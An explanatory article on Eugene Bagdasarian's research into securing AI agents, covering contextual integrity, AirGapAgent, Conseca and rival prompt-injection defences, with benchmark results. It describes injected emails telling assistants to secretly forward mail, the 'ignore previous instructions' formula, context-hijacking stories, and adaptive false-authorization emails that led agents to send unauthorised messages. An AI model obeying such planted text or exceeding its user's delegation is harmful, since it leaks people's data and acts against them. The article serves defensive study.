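# Eugene Bagdasarian on securing AI agents and contextual integrity

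## Bagdasarian's position and the ideas behind it

Eugene Bagdasarian is a computer scientist who studies the privacy and security of AI agents, systems that read email, edit files and browse the web on a person's behalf. According to his home page, he is an assistant professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he co-leads an AI security lab with Amir Houmansadr, and a part-time senior research scientist at Google. He earned an engineering degree and worked as a software engineer at Cisco before completing a doctorate at Cornell Tech. Much of his research before he turned to agents consists of attacks on machine-learning systems. He planted backdoors in federated learning, a method in which many devices train one model without pooling their data. He also showed how to make a language model generate propaganda and how to hide instructions for a model inside an image.

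Bagdasarian argues that context determines whether an agent should share data or take an action, so designers should set its permissions for each task instead of fixing them in advance. According to UMass Amherst's announcement, *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud applies this idea in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, using a design by Bagdasarian and his collaborator Lillian Tsai as a policy engine. Google's overview of the product does not mention either of them, so the attribution rests on the university's announcement.

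### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. A tool call is the agent's request to run a specific operation, such as sending an email to a given address. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the cycle. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, the software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model has enough information to finish the task.

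The danger comes from the returned result, which often contains text that somebody else wrote. In Google's example, a user named Jordan tells an agent to read the new emails each morning and process what it can. Sasha then sends Jordan an email that instructs "assistants" to forward a copy of every incoming message to an outside address and not to tell the user. Depending on how the developer built the agent, that text may enter the same context as Jordan's request, and the model may call the email tool and send the data out. This is prompt injection, an attack in which content that an agent reads leads it to act against its user's wishes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) point out in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, puts prompt injection first in its top ten for language-model applications.

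Sasha's email is crude, and a filter that looks for commands addressed to a machine might well catch it. Abdelnabi, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and Bagdasarian are more interested in an email in which someone asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. A conscientious human assistant would pay the refund only if the approval were real. The wording is the same either way, so the agent can't decide from the email alone. It also needs to know the context, and Bagdasarian turns to the philosophy of privacy for a theory of context.

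### Contextual integrity and its five parameters

Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004. It holds that an information flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the context in which it occurs, so information cannot be classified as private or public by its content alone.

A norm has five parameters, which together specify who may send what type of information about whom, to whom, and on what condition. The *sender* initiates the flow, and the *receiver* obtains the information. The *subject* is the person the information is about, who may be neither the sender nor the receiver. The *information type* is the category of data. The *transmission principle* is the condition that permits the flow, such as consent, a legal duty or a professional role.

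An example comes from the slides that Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, showed at HotOS, a workshop on operating systems. They ask whether sending an email is harmful, put a medical result in the email, and then draw two possible recipients, a doctor and a manager. The slides stop at the picture. With ordinary assumptions about the people involved, the five parameters come out like this:

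| Parameter | Result emailed to the doctor | Result emailed to the manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | The patient, through the agent | The patient, through the agent |
| Receiver | The doctor treating the patient | The patient's manager at work |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Information type | A medical test result | A medical test result |
| Transmission principle | The patient seeks treatment, and the doctor owes confidentiality | None: the patient has not agreed, and no duty requires disclosure |

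Only the receiver, and with it the transmission principle, differs between the two emails. As tool calls, they are almost identical, with the same attachment and a different address. A rule that simply permits or bans sending email would therefore allow both or block both.

A more specific rule, such as one that forbids sending medical results to managers, works better until the patient needs to document sick leave and tells the agent to send the result to the manager. The patient's consent has changed the transmission principle, but the rule still blocks what the patient wants to send. If the result belongs to the patient's adult daughter, the subject is a different person and the patient's consent is no longer enough. If the attachment is a note that gives only the date of return to work, the information type has changed, and the manager has a much better claim to see it.

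When a new practice conflicts with an established norm, Nissenbaum's theory calls for evaluating whether the norm deserves defending. The evaluation considers the interests and preferences of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purpose of the context. This part of the theory is difficult for software to apply. A program can try to identify the five parameters of an information flow, but deciding whether a norm is good takes judgment, and people often disagree about such judgments. There are also few settled norms for AI agents to start from.

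Contextual integrity is about information, but agents also take actions that disclose none, such as deleting a folder. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to these actions by treating any action as a flow from the source of a request, through the agent, to whatever the action affects. The sender is the source of the request, which may be the user, a third party, another agent, or a file of instructions that the agent loaded from an untrusted repository. The receiver may be a shared system that the tool call modifies. The subject is anyone whose data or interests the action affects, and the information type extends to the tool call and its side effects. The transmission principle becomes the delegation, meaning the scope of action the user has granted the agent.

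This mapping stretches the vocabulary, since "receiver" is not a natural word for a deleted folder. But it helps classify attacks, because many prompt injections supply a false value for one of the parameters. Text that imitates a system message gives a false sender. An attacker who writes the old formula "ignore previous instructions" or invents an approval from a department head is claiming authority they lack, which is a false transmission principle. In the medical example, an attacker could email the patient's agent to say that company policy requires staff to copy test results to their managers.

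Nissenbaum has helped apply her theory to AI assistants. She co-authored a position paper on the subject, with Bagdasarian as first author, which was on the September 2024 programme of PrivaCI, the annual symposium on contextual integrity. But the account of agent actions in terms of the five parameters is Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's, and an objection to it is not necessarily an objection to the original theory of privacy.

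### The argument of "Context Rules!"

Bagdasarian made the general case in "Context Rules! Privacy and Security for Future Trustworthy AI Agents", a keynote on 17 October 2025 at AISec, a workshop on AI and security held in Taipei alongside a large computer security conference. In the abstract, which ACM (2025) published with the programme, he starts from the versatility of agents, since one agent may both book a trip and answer an email, and these tasks call for different controls.

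This problem was less severe in older software. In the abstract of the HotOS paper, *Contextual Agent Security*, Bagdasaryan (2025; he has published under both spellings) observes that programs used to have limited agency in limited contexts. Hand-written policies and requests for confirmation, like the permission prompts on a phone, were imperfect but good enough. By contrast, whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email contains, whether the aim is to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk, and whether the account is for work or personal use. A developer cannot write down all such combinations beforehand, and asking each time burdens a user who wanted the agent to save them work.

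So in the keynote, Bagdasarian proposes using language models to generate the rules. The models infer the current trusted context, which is information the designer assumes an attacker cannot alter, and use it to produce restrictions on tools and data. A policy engine then enforces the restrictions deterministically. Bagdasarian had by then co-developed two systems of this kind, AirGapAgent for personal data (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024, *AirGapAgent*) and Conseca for tool calls.

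On 6 November Bagdasarian (2025) summarised the talk in a thread on the social network Bluesky. His core idea is to replace the question "can the model do X?" with "should it do X here?" Conventional access control answers something like the first question by checking whether a program has permission to send email. Having that permission doesn't settle the second question, whose answer may change from one email to the next. Bagdasarian argues that without policies that follow the context, designers either lose utility (the legitimate work that an agent still completes under a defence) or leave agents open to new attacks. The doctor and the manager illustrate both problems, the loss of utility under a ban on email and the exposure to attacks under a blanket permission.

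He divides the difficulties into three questions for agents:

- Are the outputs subjective? A generated text or image may carry spin or bias.
- Which inputs can an agent trust, given that some are ambiguous or do not match reality?
- What new problems come with system complexity, for instance with the long reasoning and action plans of research agents?

Prompt injection falls mostly under the question about inputs, where contextual permissions are most relevant. They seem less useful for outputs. A policy can limit who receives a report, but it is hard to see how it would detect that the report is slanted, and Bagdasarian does not explain this in the thread.

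He says these problems are "unsolvable in general" and that contextual policies can only mitigate them. The thread doesn't argue for this, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an informal argument the following May. An attacker can always make a claim that would justify the action if it were true, and an agent that can't check must either believe some false claims or reject some true ones. The refund email is an example. Agents that can check more, for example by asking the department head, may do better. How much better is a large part of the disagreement between Bagdasarian and his critics.

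Bagdasarian wants defences at two levels. At the model level, the language model reasons about whether an action is appropriate. At the system level, a separate component called a reference monitor checks each operation against a policy before it runs and blocks whatever the policy forbids. Combining them makes sense because a model can account for circumstances that no rule-writer foresaw but hostile text can mislead it, while the wording of an email has no effect on a fixed check in ordinary code. The protection is still incomplete, because a language model writes the policy in the keynote's design, so the monitor may enforce a bad one. In Google's product, a language model also judges each tool call against plain-English rules while the agent runs, which gives a weaker guarantee than the keynote's deterministic enforcement.

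### The course on trustworthy AI

Bagdasarian's graduate teaching has the same emphasis on building something and finding out how it breaks. In his Fall 2025 course at UMass Amherst, *CS 690*, each group of students invented an AI startup and spent the semester attacking and defending it. He required the product to handle customer data, use language models, and deal with outside parties such as customers or vendors. He suggested products such as support bots, AI tutors and business assistants. A product that meets these conditions has data worth stealing and a channel through which an attacker can reach the model.

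Students added privacy and security features to the same product week by week. They began with synthetic customer data and attacks that extract a model's training data, then moved on to personal-information filters, backdoors and attacks that waste computing power. One question in the unit on personal information asks for a scenario in which sharing something is fine in one context and harmful in another, as in the medical example.

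In the October assignment on contextual integrity, each group wrote five scenarios in which an agent works for the group's startup. The group then automated a form of context hijacking, an attack in which an outside party misdescribes the situation so that a disclosure looks appropriate. Students measured how often the attacks succeeded, implemented the AirGapAgent defence, and reported its effect on privacy and utility. They had to question the instructor's theory by considering whether contextual integrity is sufficient to ensure privacy when an agent is running and what makes it hard to put into practice. They also considered whether they would place their defences in the model, the system or both. A week later they built a prompt injection against their own product and recorded its success rate before and after adding a defence.

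He also brought the approach to undergraduate teaching. According to the spring schedule in UMass Amherst's *Course Syllabus* (2026), students in the introductory security course set up AI agents before the first graded assignment and then developed encryption between them, applying a standard topic to securing agents. The graduate course returned in September 2026 under a new number, and UMass Amherst's *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI (formerly CS 690F)* (2026) still describes it as examining which guarantees current research can and cannot provide.

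On 10 November 2025, in a class on "principled defenses", the graduate students read the Conseca paper alongside a rival, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which presents a system called CaMeL. The two papers represent the main disagreement in the field. Bagdasarian holds that agent security depends mainly on judging context, because the same request can be legitimate in one context and an attack in another. The opposing view is that it depends mainly on isolating untrusted data, so that nothing an agent reads can redirect what it does, however plausible it sounds.

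## Setting an agent's permissions by context

The case for judging context rests mainly on two systems: AirGapAgent (2024), which covers personal data, and Conseca (2025), which covers actions. In both, a language model determines what a task requires without reading anything an attacker might have written, and the rest of the system limits the agent to that.

### Withholding data before the conversation starts

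Bagdasarian and colleagues started with an agent that holds a user's personal details and deals with third-party apps, for instance to book a restaurant table. In their threat model, the app is the attacker. It knows the agent's design and prompt, the user's task and the names of the data fields, but not their values, and it can ask the agent one question.

A plain request for the user's age usually fails, because the model can tell that age has nothing to do with booking dinner. In context hijacking, the attacker misdescribes the situation to make the request seem appropriate. In the paper's example, the app says that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals everything, then asks for the user's age. In one reply, the agent reasoned that revealing an age was a small concession in the circumstances. In another, it called the message a likely scam. The attacker's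 story doesn't have to be this far-fetched. The researchers also automated the attack by telling a language model to play a game in which it had to find one convincing reason for sharing the data, and could invent circumstances or consent.

They argue that this is harder to defend against than jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules. A developer can train a model never to give out a bomb recipe. But an agent that never shared a patient's medical history would be useless, because doctors sometimes need it. An attacker therefore only has to imitate a situation in which sharing is right.

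AirGapAgent therefore uses two models. The first, called the minimiser, receives the user's task *t*, all the user's data *U* and a general privacy directive. It selects the subset *U*′ that the task needs, without seeing the third party's question *q*. The second model holds the conversation and receives only *q*, *t* and *U*′. Even an attacker who completely deceives the second model cannot extract data outside *U*′, because that model never received it.

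The drawback is that the minimiser has to predict what the task will need. A doctor's office may have a good reason to ask about habits that the user never mentioned. In that case the design passes the request to the user, who can approve the extra field. The user, rather than a model, then has to spot an attacker's false story, and people fall for phishing too.

### How well the data stayed private

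For the test, the researchers used Google's Gemini Ultra to invent 20 user profiles, each with 26 fields, such as age and religious beliefs. They wrote eight tasks by hand, such as answering a recruiter's questions or getting film recommendations. Gemini Ultra then labelled each field as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task, and the researchers inspected the labels. The privacy score is the percentage of inappropriate requests on which the agent protected the data. The utility score is the percentage of appropriate requests that it answered correctly. The researchers compared AirGapAgent with a single model that had all the data and was told to consider whether each question was appropriate before answering.

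These are the privacy scores on the easier version of the dataset, with multiple-choice answers:

| Model | Single model, plain question | Single model, hijacking | AirGapAgent, plain question | AirGapAgent, hijacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

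One manipulative question lowered privacy by 49 to 62 points without the defence, and by half a point to about ten points with it. The defence also reduced utility on plain questions from 98.9% to 88.7% with Gemini Ultra, though it barely changed utility with GPT-4. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current one might well recognise the story about an alien invasion as false, but the protection for withheld fields doesn't depend on the model doing so.

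Many of the remaining leaks come from the minimiser's mistakes. On the harder, full dataset, it released the user's name in 37% of the cases where the task didn't need it, and weekly exercise hours in 60%. Some fields also reveal others. For example, an email address often contains a name.

When the agent answered in its own words, its privacy score under attack was 84.2%, compared with 93.2% for multiple choice. The open-ended score probably understates the protection, because it counts anything except a refusal as a failure, even an invented answer. Pet ownership scored only 30%, even though the minimiser had withheld it every time.

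A more serious weakness is that the system depends on a precise task description. When the researchers gave only the general domain, such as "recommendations", average privacy fell from 96.8% to 68.6% without any hijacking. For film recommendations it fell to 50%. This matters in practice because real users are often vague. Bagdasarian has since co-written *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, a paper on unclear context for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. He also worked on a form-filling study, published the same year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, that instructs assistants to follow contextual integrity but does not test them against an adversary.

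### Writing a policy for each task

Conseca applies the same kind of isolation to actions. An agent can't summarise an inbox without reading it, hostile text included, so Tsai and Bagdasarian let Conseca's main model read everything and isolate the model that writes the rules. The system works as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a task. A policy model receives the task, the tool documentation, some example policies and the trusted context. In the prototype, the trusted context consists of email addresses and labels, file and directory names, usernames, the time and the date. The policy model sees no email text or file contents.
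2. The policy model writes a contextual policy, a set of permissions for this one task. For each tool operation, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, with which arguments, and why.
3. The agent's main model, which may have read hostile text, proposes a command.
4. Ordinary Python code compares the command with the policy. It runs an allowed command. If it denies one, it returns the reason to the main model, which can propose something else.
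5. The result of the command goes to the main model, and the cycle repeats from step 3 under the same policy.

In the example on Tsai and Bagdasarian's slides, Alice tells her agent to get her unread emails and forward any about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The policy model forbids deleting emails and creating directories, since the task needs neither. It permits sending an email only if the sender matches "alice", the recipient matches "@work.com", and the subject contains "urgent". If one of the unread emails contains an instruction to forward everything to an outside address, the main model may follow it and propose the command, but the code will reject the recipient.

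The example also shows how loose a generated policy can be. Alice wants to reach one engineer, but the trusted context doesn't include the on-call rota, so the policy allows any address at her company. The policy model's stated reason is stricter than its rule, because it requires the recipient to be on the work email list, which the code doesn't check. The pattern on the slide also doesn't require the address to end after "work.com", so it would accept "eve@work.com.example.net". Tsai and Bagdasarian propose a simpler rule language with conditions on how a value begins or ends, which would make this last mistake easier to avoid. They rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that the reasons match the rules.

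### The test of 20 tasks

The prototype used Gemini 1.5 Pro on a Linux machine with files and mailboxes for ten invented users. Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote 20 tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a report, and ran each one five times under four conditions. These included no policy, a static permissive policy that banned only deletion, and a static restrictive policy that banned every action that changes anything. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email telling the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities.

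| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Denied the injected action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Static permissive | 12.2 | No |
| Static restrictive | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The agent succeeded in 60 of 100 runs with Conseca and 61 of 100 with the permissive policy, so utility was nearly the same. The comparison with the restrictive policy is less informative because every task involved writing something, so the agent was bound to fail them all under that policy. Six tasks usually failed even without a policy, because they needed more than 100 actions or were too complex for the basic agent. With Conseca, the agent usually failed two more, which involved writing notes or summaries to a file. Tsai and Bagdasarian attribute such failures to Conseca denying steps that a task doesn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it.

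Without a policy, the agent forwarded the emails even when the user had only asked it to categorise them. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian consider forwarding appropriate in that case.

On the slides, the injection tries to get emails forwarded to an unknown "attacker" address, whereas in the paper the recipient is employee@work.com. A rule limiting recipients to company addresses would block the attacker address but not employee@work.com. To block the latter, the policy model has to infer that categorising emails doesn't require forwarding them.

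A test this small can show that the approach is feasible. A model that saw only trusted context wrote policies that allowed most of the work and stopped an attack that the permissive policy let through. The test can't establish how often Conseca stops attacks in general, because it used only one injected instruction and nobody studied the policies to find a harmful command that they would allow. Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary and ask for data from real agents.

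The two static policies are also extremes, and a competent administrator would write something in between. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents one such alternative, CSAgent, whose static policies set different rules for the same function depending on the user's intent. Permissions can therefore vary with context without a model writing them at runtime, and developers can review them in advance. But developers must also anticipate those intents, whereas Conseca is meant for tasks that nobody anticipated. The 20-task test did not include a system of this kind, so it gives little reason to prefer generated policies for a limited set of familiar jobs.

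Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the policy model sometimes lacks the context it needs. If a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model can't read the email and has to guess which actions to allow. Giving it more context would improve the policy but also create new routes for attack, since even a long email address could contain instructions. File names, which the prototype trusts, seem vulnerable to the same attack.

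Conseca also checks each action separately, so it may allow a thousand emails that are harmless individually but together flood an inbox. Generating a policy can take seconds, though developers could shorten the wait by storing policies for common tasks. Another question in the slides is when a policy should change. For dangerous actions such as unlocking a door, Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to keep using expert-written rules or require the user's confirmation.

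### Uptake at Google and OpenAI

The clearest public trace of Conseca at Google is in the documentation for Gemini CLI, a command-line agent. Its "enableConseca" security setting, which is off by default, uses a language model to generate and enforce tool policies based on the user's prompt.

The version in the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the adoption that UMass Amherst announced, differs even more from the original design because administrators write the rules and a language model applies them. One of Google Cloud's examples is a rule against automated refunds above $75. The policy engine also compares each tool call with what the user asked for. If the user asked for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the engine blocks the call.

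A model applying the rules can enforce conditions too complex to hard-code, such as verifying approvals before submitting an invoice. But this gives up some of Conseca's isolation, because the model that judges the call receives the chat history, and hostile text there could affect its decision. Google Cloud recommends using the check in addition to ordinary access controls. Its overview gives no figures for how often attacks get past the check, so the adoption is better evidence that companies find the idea usable than that it is secure.

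According to the university's notice, Bagdasarian also reported that OpenAI confirmed the data-exfiltration attack from the AirGapAgent work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attacks of this type without mentioning him or AirGapAgent, so the confirmation rests on his word. OpenAI says the attacks it sees against ChatGPT most often try to convince the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. It says most of the ones it knows about fail because safety training leads the model to refuse.

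One of OpenAI's examples is a much more believable context hijacking than the alien invasion. Outside researchers reported an email disguised as a follow-up about a company restructuring, which said the assistant had "full authorization" to process employee profiles. It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. OpenAI compares spotting such an email to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, and concludes that designers should limit the damage a successful deception can do. Bagdasarian's two systems follow the same principle. AirGapAgent withholds data at the start, while OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism checks for information leaving the conversation and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

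### Whether the systems apply contextual integrity

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity Is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, object that researchers have adopted the theory without accepting its fundamental tenets, which they warn can lead to wrong conclusions and flawed designs. They also criticise researchers for overlooking prompt sensitivity, where a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, and positional bias, where it changes with the order of the material.

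AirGapAgent is vulnerable to the main objection. It fixes three of the theory's five parameters: the subject is always the user, the sender is always the agent, and the transmission principle is always "per request". It therefore cannot take into account a receiver's promise of confidentiality, as the theory would. It replaces social norms with a short directive, which by default tells the agent to share what is necessary for the goal "for a US English speaker in North America". Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and leave a thorough analysis of norms to future work.

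The labels are also a problem. Gemini Ultra judged it appropriate to tell a recruiter about holiday preferences because an employer might need certainty when scheduling shifts. Many applicants would disagree. Other language models largely agreed with Gemini's labels, but users might not. A privacy score of 97% therefore measures agreement with one model's judgments about privacy, with some human checking.

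The experiments hold up better against the other criticisms, though not completely. The researchers generated the 208 labels 25 times, and only one varied. This tests for randomness under the same prompts, so it provides little evidence about sensitivity to wording. The open-ended questions had no answer options, so option order can't explain the large gap under hijacking between AirGapAgent's score of 84.2% and the single model's 31.3%.

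This criticism applies less to Conseca, because Tsai and Bagdasarian claim only to follow the theory's spirit. But its policy model must still apply social norms, for example to determine who is a suitable recipient.

The objection weakens the privacy scores more than the isolation behind them. If a hospital's lawyers wrote the minimiser's rules by hand, a withheld field would be just as inaccessible to an attacker. It is still uncertain whether a language model withholds the right fields.

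Some outside evidence suggests that contextual integrity helps models with such decisions. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a system prompt that adds contextual-integrity checks. On the PrivacyLens benchmark, PrivacyChecker cut the leak rate of OpenAI's o3 model from 17.4% to 7.3% in workflows with two tools, but only from 22.6% to 16.4% with three.

Bagdasarian and colleagues call for benchmarks based on the expectations of real users. A metric from *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2026) could help, because it measures how far a model's judgments of appropriateness deviate from expected values. Researchers could apply the metric to AirGapAgent's minimiser, using expectations collected from the people whose data it handles.

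## Whether prompt injection can be solved

Bagdasarian doubts that prompt injection has a complete solution. OpenAI shares this doubt, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But many researchers think they can stop most prompt injection with data-instruction separation, the strategy of preventing an agent from obeying instructions in the data it processes.

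Older software benefits from a boundary between instructions and data. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, give the example of processors that refuse to run code from memory reserved for data. A language model has no such boundary, because it reads the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Researchers have tried to create one by training the model or by building a system around it.

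### Training a model to ignore embedded instructions

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted. In one of their examples, the trusted instruction asks for a recipe and the untrusted text is the word "omelette". They add an unrelated question about the origins of yoga to the untrusted text, then train the model to prefer the answer it would have given without the question over an answer about yoga.

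An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always put the added instruction at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore whatever came last, which in an agent was often the user's real request. Putting about half of the added instructions at the beginning fixed this and raised the share of tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software.

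AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the finished model, Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14.7% for the original Llama. On another benchmark, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for effective wording succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 47.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection is not solved. They also assume that the surrounding software marks which parts of the input the model should trust.

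### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL limits what an injected instruction can do, rather than relying on the model to resist it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the user asks the agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, the quarantined model writes the summary and the program sends it. An instruction hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program that emails a stranger.

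CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs but cannot create a new one. It also tracks where each value came from, so developers can add rules about where private data may go.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee fails when agents call other agents, even if each one runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent copied text from a database into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent job applicants' details to an outside address. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

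They tested it on MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
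| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the benchmark can't measure what multi-CaMeL would add to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is immune, because adaptive attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model included.

The protection also makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by an average of 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Most of the failures happened because agents had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

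Information-flow control is a more flexible way to enforce separation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data by how far to trust it and who may read it. Once the main model has read something untrusted, a policy engine blocks that model from taking consequential actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading. An isolated model can also answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, since a yes-or-no answer leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction.

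FIDES stopped every genuine attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on. Using GPT-4o, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an agent without defences and 37.5% for an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy. Costa and colleagues explain that most of the failures they examined were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

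### The legitimate work that separation blocks

Following instructions from a file is ordinary office work, but AgentDojo contains relatively little of it. Only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* presents 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life that all require such revision. Each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page telling the customer to log in first.

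With CaMeL, no model completed any of these tasks, and no attack succeeded. GPT-4o without defences completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks on it succeeded. Meta-SecAlign had the best balance, with 55.0% utility and a 9.0% attack success rate.

Because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, CaMeL's score of zero is weak evidence of how it would perform on typical tasks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer, and these agents retained up to 57% of the performance of larger commercial models. However, an attacker could still steer the program into a harmful branch of a legitimate plan by manipulating what the quarantined model reported.

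### Testing defences with claims of approval

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the deeper reason separation fails is that, as in the refund email example, an agent that ignores every claim of approval also ignores the genuine ones.

They generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails to test existing defences. The emails in each pair differ only in one clause, which either falsely claims that the assistant already has permission to reply or says that a reply from the assistant would be welcome. Neither email contains the usual vocabulary of prompt injection.

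They first gave the emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two detectors from Meta, and measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless email. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. OpenAI similarly reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks. But the detectors were given only the email, and nobody can tell from an email alone what its recipient has authorised. The result is therefore evidence against filtering emails in isolation. It doesn't apply to CaMeL, which doesn't try to recognise attacks.

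The researchers then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and Meta-SecAlign, along with a tool for sending email. In half of the tests, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the correct sending rate was 0%. In the other half, the user authorised replies, so the correct rate was close to 100%.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false claim | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, false claim |
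| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Training against prompt injection made unauthorised sending much more common. The false claim itself added only about four points for Llama and three for Meta-SecAlign. Both models mostly failed to respect the limits of the user's request, with or without the false claim.

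The test also fell outside Meta-SecAlign's intended use. The system prompt let the agent act whenever that seemed appropriate under the user's instructions, verified policies and ordinary norms of communication. So the agent had to work out which claims carried authority, a situation Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves suggest that the model may have been trained for a simpler kind of threat.

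Llama and Meta-SecAlign both correctly sent nothing when tested on 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public challenge. But when told to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign flagged 54.6%. A model that has learned to ignore hostile text may also fail to report it, which matters if a security team relies on those reports.

### Attacks that adapt to the agent

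Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an automated attacker on 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised sending email. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could see the target agent's system prompt. It wrote an email, received feedback from a judge model and tried again, in three separate runs of up to 15 attempts each. The target, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original, unoptimised emails.

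The attacker had up to 45 chances per scenario, so some of the gap comes from persistence, but its first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The successful emails usually made the sender's claim look like the user's own instruction, and the agent couldn't check where the claim had come from. Emails written for Claude also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

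In a variant, the attacker was supposed to use persuasion alone, without inventing permission. This rarely worked on Claude. It worked 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, though the attacker sometimes broke the rule, and the researchers don't treat the figure as definitive.

The system prompt favoured the attacker by telling the agent to send email without asking the user first. A deployed agent that asked for confirmation would give the user a chance to spot the false claim. The companies have since released newer models, and these rates need to be checked on them. The low rates for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 on MultiAgentDojo don't settle the question, because those attacks did not adapt to the target.

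### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also overstep when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 300 scenarios, a user let an agent handle one kind of request from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that scope. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared agents that had never dealt with the colleague to agents that had already handled one to ten legitimate requests.

Each of another 100 scenarios had an email thread with two requests. The user had authorised the internal request, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, which involved writing to someone outside the organisation. The researchers counted how often the agent treated permission for the first as permission for the second, with and without an explicit statement that external messages needed the user's approval.

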